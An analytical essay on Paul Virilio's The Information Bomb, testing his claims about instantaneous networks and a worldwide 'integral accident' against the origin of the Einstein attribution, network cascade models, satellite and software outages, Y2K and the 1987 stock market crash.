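# Paul Virilio's The Information Bomb: Its Claims About Networked Catastrophe and Their Reception

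## Virilio, his book and the "three bombs" credited to Einstein

Paul Virilio's *The Information Bomb* (2000) is a short book about what happens to societies once computer networks let them react to one another instantly. Virilio, a French theorist of technology and war, wrote it in the late 1990s, when the Internet was changing from a military and academic network into a commercial one. He compares the power of such networks to that of nuclear weapons, saying that the information bomb breaks up the peace between nations as the atom bomb breaks up matter (p. 63). He credits the idea to Albert Einstein, who he says warned of three bombs, the atomic, the informational and the demographic.

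### The author and his subject

Virilio (1932–2018), the son of an Italian communist father and a Breton mother, spent the war in Nantes. He was eleven when Allied bombers destroyed, by his count, 8,000 buildings there in two raids in September 1943. "War made me understand the fragility of appearances," he told Luisa Futoransky in *Interview + Glossary with Virilio* (1999). A few years after the raids he became a Christian, and a priest who worked at a Renault plant baptised him. Virilio dated this to 1949, but the European Graduate School's short biography, *Paul Virilio*, gives 1950. He made stained glass with Matisse and Braque and studied at the Sorbonne under Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the philosopher of perception, according to Literariness' *Key Theories of Paul Virilio* (2018). He also spent ten years photographing the German bunkers on the Atlantic coast, and with the architect Claude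 Parent he built a church at Nevers that looks like one. After the revolt of May 1968, the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris secured him a chair, according to *New Left Review*, and he kept it until he retired in 1997.

Virilio called his field dromology, the study of speed as a force that shapes politics, war and society. He writes that speed is concentrated just as wealth is accumulated, and that faster transport and messages allowed feudal lords, kings and nation states to govern scattered populations from a centre (p. 11). In his view, speed also does harm. He told Futoransky that people expected the early railways to bring universal democracy, but then the German army came by train in the First World War. He denied being against technology, but he objected to treating machines as idols and called himself a resister, in the wartime French sense.

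### The book and its vocabulary

The Paris publisher Galilée published the original, *La bombe informatique*, in 1998 in a series that Virilio edited, and Verso published Chris Turner's English translation two years later. The book has fourteen numbered, untitled chapters. Some had already appeared between 1996 and 1998 in three German-language newspapers, in Frankfurt, Zurich and Vienna, and they still read like columns. Virilio often starts from a news item, such as the Australian cancer patient who ended his life in 1996 by clicking "yes" on a computer that his doctor had programmed (pp. 4–5), and within a page or two he is discussing the fate of science or mankind. His footnotes mostly cite *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and the French weeklies, and reviewers have complained about the quality of the evidence.

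*Informatique* is the French word for computing. Turner translates *krach informatique* as "computer crash" (p. 133) but *bombe informatique*, in the book's title, as "information bomb", which suggests to a reader without French that the trouble is too much information. Dénes Tamás (2015) reads it this way in *Of Slowness in the Age of Speed*, judging that the bomb has already gone off and pointing to the volume of data that the world now produces. Virilio, however, told Futoransky that the threat came from information being instantaneous, and from people and machines reacting to it at once, rather than from information itself.

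He explains this with two terms from engineering, feedback and real time. Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as input. A thermostat uses feedback to correct the temperature, measuring the warmth its heater has produced and switching the heater off. Feedback can also run away, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up and amplifies its own sound repeatedly until it becomes a howl. Engineers call systems that work through such loops cybernetic, and Virilio stretches the word to cover almost anything that runs on networked computers. A system works in real time when it handles events as fast as they occur. A share price sent by letter reaches a distant city days late, and the reply takes days more. On a screen, everybody sees the price at the same moment, their reactions change it, and a second later they can react to the new price.

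Virilio worries about the combination of real time and feedback. Until the nineteenth century, he writes, the time it took messages and people to travel kept societies at a healthy distance from one another. Now the feedback of human activities never stops, and it threatens to cause an accident of which a stock market crash "might be a symptom" (p. 9). A single "world time" replaces the local times in which regions and nations had made their own history (pp. 116–118). "Here no longer exists; everything is now," he writes (p. 116). In the French edition he remarks that interaction is really just a more flattering name for reaction (p. 137), and near the end of the book he says that the information in a message is less its content than the speed of its feedback (p. 143).

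Virilio nearly always has in mind feedback that amplifies itself, as when a microphone howls, and hardly ever feedback that corrects errors, as in a thermostat. This is a real gap, because delay often causes the damage in a correcting loop. A heater that responds late overshoots the target temperature in one direction and then the other. Faster feedback can therefore steady a system or wreck it, depending on the kind of loop.

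### Atom bomb and information bomb

Virilio defines the atom bomb and the information bomb together (p. 63). The atom bomb could use the energy of radioactivity to smash matter; the information bomb can use "the interactivity of information to wreck the peace between nations". His physics is loose, because an atom bomb gets its energy from fission, whereas radioactivity is the spontaneous decay of unstable nuclei. In fission, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Fission would have suited Virilio's comparison better, because in a network, too, one reaction sets off the next. He does write of chain reactions elsewhere (p. 133).

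A harder problem is that Virilio keeps changing what he means by the information bomb. He defines it on p. 63, in a chapter about commercial spying and aggressive advertising, and follows the definition with a modest example in which unscrupulous small businessmen swamp a competitor's server with bulk e-mail. By p. 112 the explosion is a "visual crash", which he expects once five million live cameras are online and several hundred million people can watch them at the same time. On p. 132 the bomb is a candidate for the new absolute weapon of the United States, with electronics taking over the role of nuclear physics. Two pages later its detonator is the integral accident, a failure that could happen everywhere at once. The reviewer in *New Left Review* included still more under the term, such as mobile phones, zero-hour contracts and the loss of privacy to data banks.

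A weapon, an accident and a change in working life call for different remedies. Deterrence, for example, can keep an enemy from using a weapon but can't prevent an accident. Virilio argues that in information warfare nobody can tell an attack from a breakdown any more (pp. 141–143), and he would probably give this as his reason for treating weapons and accidents together. That may be true of some failures of some networks, but it does not explain what bulk e-mail and zero-hour contracts have in common with weapons or accidents.

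He also supports the sequence with a small theory of history. If information is the third dimension of matter, after mass and energy, then each has its own kind of war (p. 140). Wars of mass ran from the ancient invasions to the massed firepower of the modern European armies. Gunpowder and, above all, atomic weapons brought wars of energy. The war of information comes next. The theory depends on the premise that information is a dimension of matter, for which Virilio gives no argument. Gunpowder is also hard to classify as energy when the theory counts the firepower of armies as mass.

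### From the demographic bomb to the genetic bomb

Virilio begins with the ordinary meaning of "demographic bomb", a population that grows too fast, but quickly turns to genetics. He says computers are as indispensable for deciphering the genetic code and mapping the human genome as they are for developing atomic weapons. In his account, the genome map opens the way to a new eugenics, in which artificial selection of human beings replaces natural selection (p. 136).

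Virilio suspects that population growth will push the industrial use of living matter beyond treating patients and helping infertile couples, and back to the old dream of the "new man". In this vision, an improved human type will deserve to survive, and ordinary people will have to disappear, as the "savage" once did, so as not to clutter up a small planet (p. 136). In his account, the eugenics of the Nazi camps still served the politics of a state, whereas the new kind is driven entirely by a commercial science aimed at privatizing humanity's genetic heritage (p. 132). He concludes that the genetic bomb and the information bomb now form a single "weapons system" that endangers the principle of individual life, which he considers a deeper threat than the killing of a population (p. 140). Verso's advertising for *The Information Bomb* refers to an era of "genetic and information bombs" but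 leaves out the demographic bomb.

Virilio took his examples from the newspapers of the day. Richard Seed had announced that he would clone a human being. Two American agencies were paying $3 billion for the Human Genome Project, and the geneticist Craig Venter had just founded a company to read the whole genome in three years for $200 million (pp. 136–137). Venter's plan shows a private company competing with a publicly funded project for genetic data, and no one could have read a genome without computers. But the examples do not show anyone proposing to select human beings because the planet is overpopulated. Virilio raises that step only as a suspicion, asking whether we are "not right to suspect" it.

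Virilio is wrong to describe human cloning as something that becomes possible through a computer read-out of the genome map (p. 132). The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, moved the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They did not need to know the sequence of any gene. Computers do matter a great deal for reading genomes and for choosing among embryos by their genes, so embryo selection, rather than cloning, can still support the fear of computer-aided eugenics.

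Virilio has by now changed the list that he says he took from Einstein. Its three dangers were separate, but he now treats two of them as offshoots of the third. He told Futoransky that neither the atom bomb nor the genetic bomb is thinkable without the information bomb.

### What Einstein said

Virilio credits Einstein with the warning in two places. On p. 112 he writes that Einstein announced the information bomb "back in the 1950s". On p. 135 he lists all three bombs and says Einstein evoked them "in the early 1960s", although Einstein died in April 1955. The French edition has the same two dates, "dès les années 50" (p. 126) and "au début des années 60" (p. 149), so the translator did not introduce the error. Neither passage has a footnote to support the attribution.

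Virilio had told the story before, and he told it again afterwards, a little differently each time. In a 1995 article for *Le Monde diplomatique*, part of which Elon University reproduces in a collection of predictions, he wrote that Einstein had talked in the 1950s about "the second bomb", and he linked the remark to a new kind of disinformation that chokes the senses. In February 1999 he told Futoransky that Einstein's sentence about three bombs had marked him for good, and that Einstein had said it in the late 1950s, some time before he died. That date is impossible too, though the English text of the interview is a rough translation and may have garbled it. Virilio added that there was no "informatics" at the time.

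The only reference near the definition of the information bomb is the footnote on p. 63, which cites Virilio's 1995 conversation with the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler for the television channel Arte. The conversation was already titled *La bombe informatique*, three years before the book, so it helps to date Virilio's phrase. It is not independent evidence that Einstein said the words credited to him, because Virilio was one of the two speakers.

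A possible source is Abbé Pierre (1912–2007), the French priest and former Resistance member who founded the Emmaus movement for the homeless. An unsigned article, Fandom's *Abbé Pierre*, says he met Einstein at Princeton in 1948 to discuss the "three nuclear explosions" and to call for a worldwide disarmament movement. *New Left Review* attributes Virilio's conversion to the influence of Abbé Pierre's worker-priests, and Literariness says the two men worked together after Virilio joined a housing committee in 1992. Virilio could well have heard the story from him directly.

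That remains a guess, and the evidence for it is poor. The paragraph on Fandom is tagged "citation needed" and does not list the three explosions. The word "nuclear" also does not fit an informational or a demographic explosion. In 1948 the phrase might have meant only the three explosions of 1945, at the test site in New Mexico, at Hiroshima and at Nagasaki. Even if Abbé Pierre did speak of an atomic, an informational and a demographic explosion, the saying would still be one man's memory of a private conversation, which another man passed on decades later with the wrong date.

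Einstein's warnings about nuclear weapons, by contrast, are on record. In November 1946, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed six statements from his committee of atomic scientists. The committee said that atomic bombs would become cheap and plentiful, that there was no military defence against them, that other nations would rediscover the secret, and that only international control and the end of war could solve the problem. In a February 1950 speech, preserved in Larousse's *Albert Einstein, février 1950*, he warned that the hydrogen bomb would make it technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and so end all life on Earth. No such document records him warning of an information bomb or a demographic bomb, so the saying should count as hearsay. It has nevertheless begun to circulate as fact. Tamás states that Einstein created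 the expression "information bomb", citing Virilio's book.

Virilio's argument does not depend on Einstein. He claims its central comparison, that interactivity is to information what radioactivity is to energy, as his own, and says he pointed it out "some considerable time ago" (p. 134). The definition on p. 63 does not mention Einstein, and the change from population to genetics is plainly Virilio's. Einstein's name adds authority by making a worry of the 1990s look like a prophecy come true, and by crediting a physicist with a comparison between physics and computer networks that no physicist is known to have made.

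## The argument that connected computers invite a worldwide accident

Virilio spreads his argument about a worldwide accident over three chapters, among news items about satellites and summit meetings, so a reader has to put the steps in order.

### From lost delay to chain reaction

The argument starts from the delays that once separated societies (p. 9). Virilio does not explain how a delay protects anyone, but a bank failure can serve as an example. When news of the failure took two weeks to reach the next country, the bank's creditors might have rescued it before anyone abroad had time to panic. Instant links remove this delay, so everybody reacts while the failure is still going on.

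The next step in Virilio's argument is feedback. He writes that the global network carries "the systemic risk of a chain reaction of damage", and he compares the Internet to the *Titanic* on its way to the iceberg (p. 107). Whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If the number is 0.5, one failure leads to half a failure, then a quarter, for a total of about two. At 0.9, the total is about ten. Above 1, the damage can continue until nothing is left to fail. Virilio gives no such number, but his argument depends on it rising above 1 once links are instant, because people and machines then pass the damage on before anyone can step in.

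The resulting accident has no location and could happen everywhere at once (p. 134). It could contain many different kinds of accident, like a cluster bomb, and halt the life of one or more continents (p. 142). Virilio calls this integral accident the "true detonator" of the information bomb, and thinks it matters far more than viruses or the "logical bombs" that hackers hide in software (p. 134). He does not say why, but perhaps it is because an enemy has to write and plant a virus, whereas the integral accident needs only the connections that every country is building.

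In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, a 2000 conversation with the British media theorist John Armitage, Virilio says that the atom bomb caused a specific accident in one place, while the global accident of the information bomb resembles what people at the stock exchange call systemic risk. The comparison gives his idea a plainer name. It also helps his argument, because economists can model systemic risk and, within limits, measure it.

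His favourite comparison, with radioactivity, is less useful. He writes that radiation does its harm discreetly and in many forms, up to general contamination, and his Internet example is the rumour and suspicion around President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky (p. 108). In the 1995 article that Elon University preserves in part, the phrase "financial bubble" reminds him of the cloud from Chernobyl. The comparison illustrates how harm can cross borders unseen, but it doesn't support any conclusion about networks. Fallout thins out with distance and decays at a fixed rate whatever anyone does, while a faulty file is just as harmful after crossing the world and can then be deleted.

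Virilio also makes his prediction hard to refute. He says the chain reaction will come "as soon as globalization has become effective", and that the Asian crash of 1997 would have spread worldwide instantly if the computerized market had really been global (pp. 107–108). By that reasoning, a failure that does not spread worldwide cannot count against his prediction. Yet in the next paragraph he says that the information bomb "has just exploded" (p. 108).

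### Attack, breakdown and deterrence

If a failure can start anywhere and spread everywhere, governments will want to know who or what caused it. Virilio thinks they won't be able to tell an attack from a breakdown, because a message's speed now matters more than its content, and he borrows the "indeterminacy principle" of quantum physics to describe the result (p. 143). The analogy is poor because the limit in quantum physics holds however long anybody investigates, while uncertainty about a broken computer usually shrinks as engineers examine the records and parts. His worry is serious for the first minutes or hours, when a government might strike back before it knows what happened. He notes with alarm that American officials wanted to make military strikes on Iraq "automatic" (p. 109).

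As a remedy, Virilio proposes a new "societal" deterrence, with automatic circuit-breakers that would keep the "social cores of nations" from overheating or even splitting (p. 108). A household circuit-breaker cuts the current when it gets too high, but Virilio does not say what the social version would cut, at what level or on whose authority. It would also limit damage rather than deter anybody.

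By p. 134, "deterrence" has come to mean the power that the United States gains over other nations because the accident threatens them. In the conversation with Armitage, Virilio says this "second deterrence" would return America to its position in 1945, when it alone had the atom bomb. He cites the graphite bombs that cut off Serbia's electricity in the Kosovo war of 1999. They show that a rich alliance can deliberately cause a local accident by switching off a small country's power. But a global accident would make a poor weapon, since it would also hit the United States, which depended on computers as heavily as any country.

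### Decisions handed to machines

Virilio opens the book with two cases of machines that react at once and so leave people no time to decide. In one, Bob Dent, an Australian cancer patient, was connected to a computer-controlled drip. After a legal waiting period of nine days, he read on the screen that one more "yes" would bring a lethal injection within thirty seconds (p. 5). Virilio calls the computer a "buck-passing machine" that removes both the doctor's responsibility and the patient's guilt. The French edition describes it more exactly as a machine for transferring the doctor's own responsibility (p. 15).

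The case shows how a machine can make it unclear who performed an act, but it does not show a machine deciding anything. Dent chose to die, Northern Territory law required doctors, including a psychiatrist, to examine him first, and the computer carried out the last step.

Virilio's other case is a "doomsday machine" that could have started a nuclear war automatically. He says the collapse of the Soviet Union interrupted its development (p. 6), but the Soviet Union finished a system of this kind, called Perimeter, in the mid-1980s. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the version they built, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear attack, but a few duty officers in a bunker had the final decision. The history supports Virilio's fear, since planners did consider leaving the decision to a machine,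 but their rejection of the idea counts against his sense that nobody can resist the trend.

Virilio extends the worry to politics with "automatic democracy", in which the kind of reactions that opinion polls and audience ratings measure replace deliberation (p. 109). He calls it a reflex democracy without reflection. The idea goes back at least to the 1995 article. In the parts of it that Elon University reproduces, he cites Silvio Berlusconi's "media-coup" of March 1994 as an early Italian example. According to Elon University, he was also alarmed that American politicians such as Ross Perot and Newt Gingrich were talking about "virtual democracy".

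By 2002 the main accident had become the complete synchronization of the world's opinions and emotions, which Virilio and the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove (2002) discuss as an "absolute accident" in a video conversation in *Konflikte*. Virilio says that industry standardized products but the new technologies synchronize people, which he considers a tyranny that even Orwell did not foresee. De Kerckhove answers that rebelling against globalization is like rebelling against a tidal wave, and that mankind has survived terrible transitions before, such as the two centuries of war that followed the printing press. Virilio replies that he objects to instantaneity, not to globalization as such. Neither asks whether people who see the same pictures at the same moment come to feel the same way about them, though the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they discuss at length, drew very different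 reactions in different countries.

Virilio's objection to automatic democracy is also hard to reconcile with his call, one page earlier, for automatic circuit-breakers. A breaker that had to wait for a parliament to deliberate would be useless against an instant chain reaction. Protection that fast requires letting machines make at least some decisions, and he never says which ones.

### When links absorb a shock

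Connections also help people cope when one system fails. Virilio acknowledges this when he reports that National Public Radio, the American public broadcaster, used the Internet to reach some of its 600 local stations after the Galaxy IV satellite failed in May 1998 (p. 142). The satellite's owner, PanAmSat, also found spare capacity on other satellites and helped customers move to it, according to SpaceWar's *PanAmSat Implements Contingency Plan*. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that satellites in turn carried critical communications when ground lines were down after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

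Virilio attributes the Internet's resilience to its military origin as a system built to withstand the effects of an atomic explosion (p. 142). This is a common mistake. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation did design a network to survive a nuclear attack in the early 1960s, but the builders of Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner, mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers. Both designs cut messages into small packets, which can take another path when a link breaks.

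So links can spread damage or absorb it. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models this for banks that lend to one another. Each bank has a cushion, the money it has left after paying its creditors outside the network, so *n* banks with a cushion of *c* each can together absorb a loss of *nc*. The paper proves that, in the model, whether links spread or absorb one bank's loss depends on whether that loss is larger or smaller than *nc*.

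If ten banks each have a cushion of 10 and one of them loses 55, that bank uses up its own 10 and fails to pay the other 45. If the banks form a ring, each owing money only to the next, the second bank absorbs 10 and passes on 35, the third passes on 25, and five banks default in all before the loss runs out. If every bank owes money equally to all the others, the 45 splits into nine losses of 5, and no other bank defaults. More links make the system safer when the loss is below the total cushion, which is 100 here.

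If the first bank instead loses 150, and the debts between the banks are large enough to carry the loss, it passes on 140 in the fully linked network. Each of the nine others loses more than 15, and all ten default. If the banks were split into two separate groups of five, only the first group would fail, though creditors outside the network would bear more of the loss. Above the threshold, then, the links that protected the banks from smaller losses make them fail together, and a network of clusters with weak links between them is safer. Virilio's circuit-breakers make sense here as a way to split one network into clusters in an emergency.

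*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) examines a case closer to Virilio's fears, in which power stations need computers to control them and the computers need power from the stations. In a single random network where each node has four links on average, a large connected part survives until about 75 per cent of the nodes have failed. If every node also depends on a partner in a second network of the same kind, and vice versa, both networks collapse once about 39 per cent of the nodes in one of them have failed. This collapse is sudden, whereas the connected part of a single network shrinks gradually.

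Speed plays no part in either model. The results depend on the size of the shock and on who depends on whom, and they would be the same whether each step took a second or a month. This is a problem for Virilio, who blames speed for nearly everything. His argument is stronger if it rests on the fact that speed leaves people less time to cut a link or send help.

### What happened to Galaxy IV

Virilio uses the failure of the Galaxy IV satellite as his main example of an event that could be either an attack or a breakdown. He writes that the satellite's computer shifted its position slightly on 19 May 1998, and that some 40 million Americans lost their pager messages. He asks whether this was an accident or "a full-scale test for infowar", and says that nobody can be certain (pp. 141–142). The disruption was as large as he says. GAO reports that 80 to 90 per cent of 45 million American pagers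 were affected for two to four days, and that the failure blocked credit card authorization at places such as petrol pumps.

The satellite had two computers to keep it pointing at the Earth, a main control processor and a backup. The morning after the failure, PanAmSat's chief technology officer said that the main processor had developed an anomaly and that the automatic switch to the backup had also failed, according to the trade newsletter RF Current (1998). Less than three months later, the manufacturer, Hughes, gave an explanation, which Energy Daily's *HS 601 Satellite Launches Ready To Resume* (1998) reprints. Crystals thinner than a human hair, called "tin whiskers", can grow out of pure tin plating. One had most probably bridged a gap in a relay in one of the processors and caused a short circuit. Hughes regarded the failure of the other processor as a random event.

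The sources differ slightly on which processor had the whisker. Hughes described the "second" failure on Galaxy IV as the random one, but NASA's *Whisker Failures* attributes the loss of the backup on 19 May to a suspected whisker and the earlier failure to something else. Hughes may not have used "second" to mean the later failure.

Some space scientists proposed a different cause. After a series of solar eruptions in late April and early May, the space around the Earth filled with very fast electrons, as Carlowicz (2002) describes in *Storms from the Sun*. Such electrons can lodge deep in a satellite's insulation and build up a charge until the charge is released like a small bolt of lightning. *Disturbed space environment may have been related to pager satellite failure* suggests that this may have caused the failure, or at least made it worse. Both explanations could be true, because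 the whisker explains the failure of only one of the two processors.

Virilio is right that nobody could be certain of the cause, since the satellite could not be retrieved, but the evidence left less doubt than he suggests. Two other satellites of the same model lost a processor to the same kind of short circuit within seven weeks, and NASA lists eight satellites with suspected whisker failures, four of which were lost completely. Nothing in these accounts points to an attack.

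Galaxy IV's failure does not fit his theory either. Tens of millions of people depended on one machine, and it broke, with no chain reaction or feedback. Many satellites had the same flawed tin plating, which sounds more like an integral accident, but the failures on NASA's list were spread over the years from 1998 to 2006.

### The year 2000

Virilio also names the year 2000 problem as a global accident that might halt the life of continents (p. 142). Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900 and date calculations would go wrong. He reports that the CIA was tracking each country's progress on repairs, and that the US Senate and the Bank for International Settlements had set up committees (p. 133). He places the bank in New York, though it is in Basel. He interprets this as the "first great global manoeuvre" in information warfare and as a way to pressure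 countries that resisted free trade, but offers no evidence that anyone used the problem that way.

Very little happened. Electricity and telephones kept working almost everywhere. The Pentagon couldn't process pictures from some spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result in a screening test for Down's syndrome. Errors like the one in Sheffield did real harm, but they remained local.

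People still disagree about why the arrival of the year 2000 was so calm. The US Department of Commerce put the cost of US repairs at about $100 billion. Engineers such as Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem in Britain, say that testers prevented serious failures by finding and fixing many faults. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), argues that the danger was overrated, because countries and small firms that had done little also came through well. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries and firms relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that most unrepaired faults would have been minor. It is weaker evidence about the large banking and telephone systems, because their owners had repaired them nearly everywhere and nobody knows how they would have performed otherwise.

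The year 2000 problem was also an odd example for Virilio to choose. The flaw was in individual machines and could do damage without a network. It also struck mostly at local midnight. New Zealand reached the new year many hours before New York, so American engineers could watch what happened there. They had this warning because of differences in local time, which Virilio thought world time had abolished.

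### Two recent failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but CrowdStrike's software expected only 20, so the computers crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion as a direct result.

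The CrowdStrike failure comes closer to what Virilio described than anything in his book, because instant distribution made the same fault appear on every continent within about an hour. Releasing the update to a few thousand machines first would have exposed the fault with little damage. But the 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than one per cent of those running Windows, and they did not infect others. Apple and Linux computers were unaffected. CrowdStrike also said within hours that its own update was the cause, so the confusion between accident and attack did not last long.

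Feedback played a larger part in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted services such as Snapchat and Signal for much of a day. According to Amazon, two automatic programs conflicted while updating an address record and left it empty, so other systems could not find an important database in Virginia. Engineers restored the record in about three hours, but the system that manages the rented servers then had so much delayed work that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it had to start them again. The engineers broke this loop by limiting the flow of new work and turning off some of the automatic switching, which put a delay back into the system. The failure was centred on one of Amazon's regions, and most of the Internet kept running.

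## Whether program trading caused the 1987 crash

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 per cent. Virilio writes that program trading automated the actions of traders on Wall Street and other exchanges, that a "speculative Big Bang" came at about the same time, and that the crash soon followed (pp. 128–129). The Big Bang is presumably the deregulation of the London stock exchange in October 1986. The exchanges then had to install "circuit breakers", which halt trading after a large fall, but these did not prevent the Asian crash of autumn 1997. He concludes that real time deprived people in the markets of "the thinking time essential to rational action" (p. 129).

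Virilio lists the events in order and leaves the reader to infer that program trading caused the crash. Earlier, he says only that a stock market crash "might be a symptom" of an accident of interactivity (p. 9). Still, the passage implies that automatic selling triggered more automatic selling and that people had no time to stop it. Both claims can be tested against the records of the crash.

### Index arbitrage and portfolio insurance

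Program trading means buying or selling baskets of shares by computer according to preset rules. Investigators of the crash focused on two strategies, index arbitrage and portfolio insurance. Both use stock index futures, contracts traded in Chicago that track an index of shares traded mainly in New York.

Index arbitrage exploits price gaps between the futures market in Chicago and the stock market in New York. Suppose the shares in an index cost $100 while the future, after allowing for interest and dividends, costs $98. An arbitrageur sells the shares, buys the future and keeps the $2, because the two prices must meet when the contract expires. These trades push the prices back together, so a fall in futures prices in Chicago lowers share prices in New York within minutes.

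Portfolio insurance limits an investor's losses by selling as prices fall. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million must never drop below a floor of $90 million, so it has a cushion of $10 million. It holds shares worth five times the cushion, or $50 million, and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall 4 per cent, the fund loses $2 million and is worth $98 million. The cushion is now $8 million, so the fund can hold only $40 million in shares and must sell $8 million of the $48 million it has left. A further 3 per cent fall costs it $1.2 million and requires another $4.8 million of sales.

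Each sale is four times the loss that prompted it. If many funds follow the rule, their sales can lower prices and trigger more sales, which is the amplifying feedback that Virilio fears. The selling dies down if buyers absorb the shares without a large fall in price, and escalates if they do not.

The insurance also fails if prices drop too far before the fund can sell. A sudden fall of 22.6 per cent would cost the fund in this example $11.3 million and leave it below its floor.

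Portfolio insurers used models derived from option pricing and mostly sold futures, which were cheaper to trade than stocks. Their trading was less automatic than Virilio suggests. They ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches, according to the Federal Reserve economist Carlson (2007) in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

### Who sold, and how much

President Reagan gave the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, 60 days to explain the crash. Its staff collected transaction records from the exchanges and spoke to hundreds of people in the markets. According to its report, the fall began on 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then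 sold regardless of price. Other firms expected these sales and tried to sell first, which lowered prices and led the insurers to sell more. Index arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares.

That is close to the loop Virilio describes, except that it also depended on people guessing what the models would do next. Portfolio insurers' sales were large but far from the whole market. On 19 October three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, when the New York Stock Exchange traded about $21 billion. Three insurers also sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion of shares. Insurers made about 40 per cent of futures sales, excluding those by market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell.

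Regulators disagreed about the effects of this selling. Carlson reports that the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, blamed portfolio insurance in *The October 1987 Market Break* (1988) for concentrating and speeding up the selling. The staff also thought other investors may have held back from buying because they could not tell how much more selling was coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, replied that portfolio insurance was one source of selling among many. The acting head of the futures regulator, Kalo Hineman, said that the trading patterns in his agency's data did not fit a downward spiral. Each body was more inclined to blame the market it did not run or regulate, so their conclusions are weak evidence without the figures. GAO's *Financial Markets* (January 1988) reported that most experts blamed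 a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

The SEC staff's point about hidden selling is the most useful because it explains how a minority of sellers could move prices so far. Investors can protect themselves by buying put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price. *Two mysterious crashes*, a McGraw Hill textbook supplement, explains that too few index options were on sale in 1987, so portfolio insurers imitated them by trading. As a result, nobody could see how much selling a fall in prices would trigger.

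*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) uses a model to show that a mechanical sale lowers the price much more if buyers mistake it for a sign that the seller knows bad news. Hayne Leland had helped invent portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in the answer, but the model hardly excuses the strategy. It suggests that announcing the sales in advance would have helped more than slowing them down.

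### Time to think

Investors had more time to think than Virilio implies. The *Wall Street Journal* had warned on 12 October that portfolio insurance could snowball, and the S&P 500, a broader American index, fell more than 9 per cent in the week ending Friday 16 October. The insurers still had sales to make after the weekend. Carlson notes that some aggressive institutions anticipated those sales and wanted to sell first. The weekend gave these institutions two days to prepare.

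Much of the information on Monday was also late. By 10 o'clock, half an hour after the opening, 95 stocks that made up 30 per cent of the S&P 500's value had not started trading, so the index still used Friday's prices for them. Arbitrageurs who relied on it sold shares for much less than they expected and then rushed to buy futures, which briefly pushed prices up. The New York exchange reported some trades more than an hour late, and investors did not know whether their orders had gone through. Virilio could answer that computers were sending orders faster than the exchange could handle them. That is true, but an exchange can fix this with faster equipment, which is not the remedy he had in mind.

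The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to American investors that week and received nearly 1,000 replies. No single news story accounted for what they did. Many said they had reacted mainly to the fall in prices itself, and formal portfolio insurance made up only a small part of investors' plans to sell if prices dropped. The survey is good evidence that fear can produce the feedback without a computer program. It can't show how much the programs added, because it counted investors rather than dollars, and ten sellers accounted for half of the futures volume outside market making.

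The payments that followed the crash better support Virilio's belief that delay protects people. Anyone holding futures must deposit cash, called margin, when their position loses value. After Monday's fall, the Chicago exchange demanded about ten times the usual amount, due before the market opened on Tuesday. If a large firm had failed to pay, others might not have received their money, which is how systemic risk spreads. Federal Reserve officials telephoned the big New York banks and urged them to keep lending. Carlson quotes a newspaper report that Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with the normal $200–400 million. The night between the two trading days gave officials and bankers time to act.

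### Whether the links made it worse

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that stocks, futures and options were in effect one market, and that much of the trouble came when they stopped acting as one. This is nearly the opposite of what Virilio would expect, which is that markets become safer when something cuts the links between them. After midday on Monday, the New York exchange's order system had become too slow for arbitrage. The stock and futures markets became disconnected, and both went nearly into free fall. On Tuesday the exchange barred arbitrage programs from the system. By noon the futures price implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700.

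What happened next supports Virilio. At 12.15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended trading in the futures, and shares in New York began to recover. They fell again when the futures reopened just after one o'clock. Some observers thought the low futures price had led investors to expect shares to drop. But companies were also announcing share buybacks, and these announcements helped produce a lasting rise later in the afternoon. A pause of less than an hour, with other events affecting prices, cannot show whether cutting the link was the right policy.

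### Markets with little program trading

If American program trading had been the main cause, the American market should have fallen further than others. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20 per cent that month. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currencies, though the eleventh smallest in a common currency. Markets with computer-directed trading tended to fall less than those without it.

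The best predictor of each market's fall was its beta, a measure of how strongly it had moved with a world index since 1981. A market with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 15 per cent when the world index falls 10 per cent. Once Roll took beta into account, differences in trading rules mattered little.

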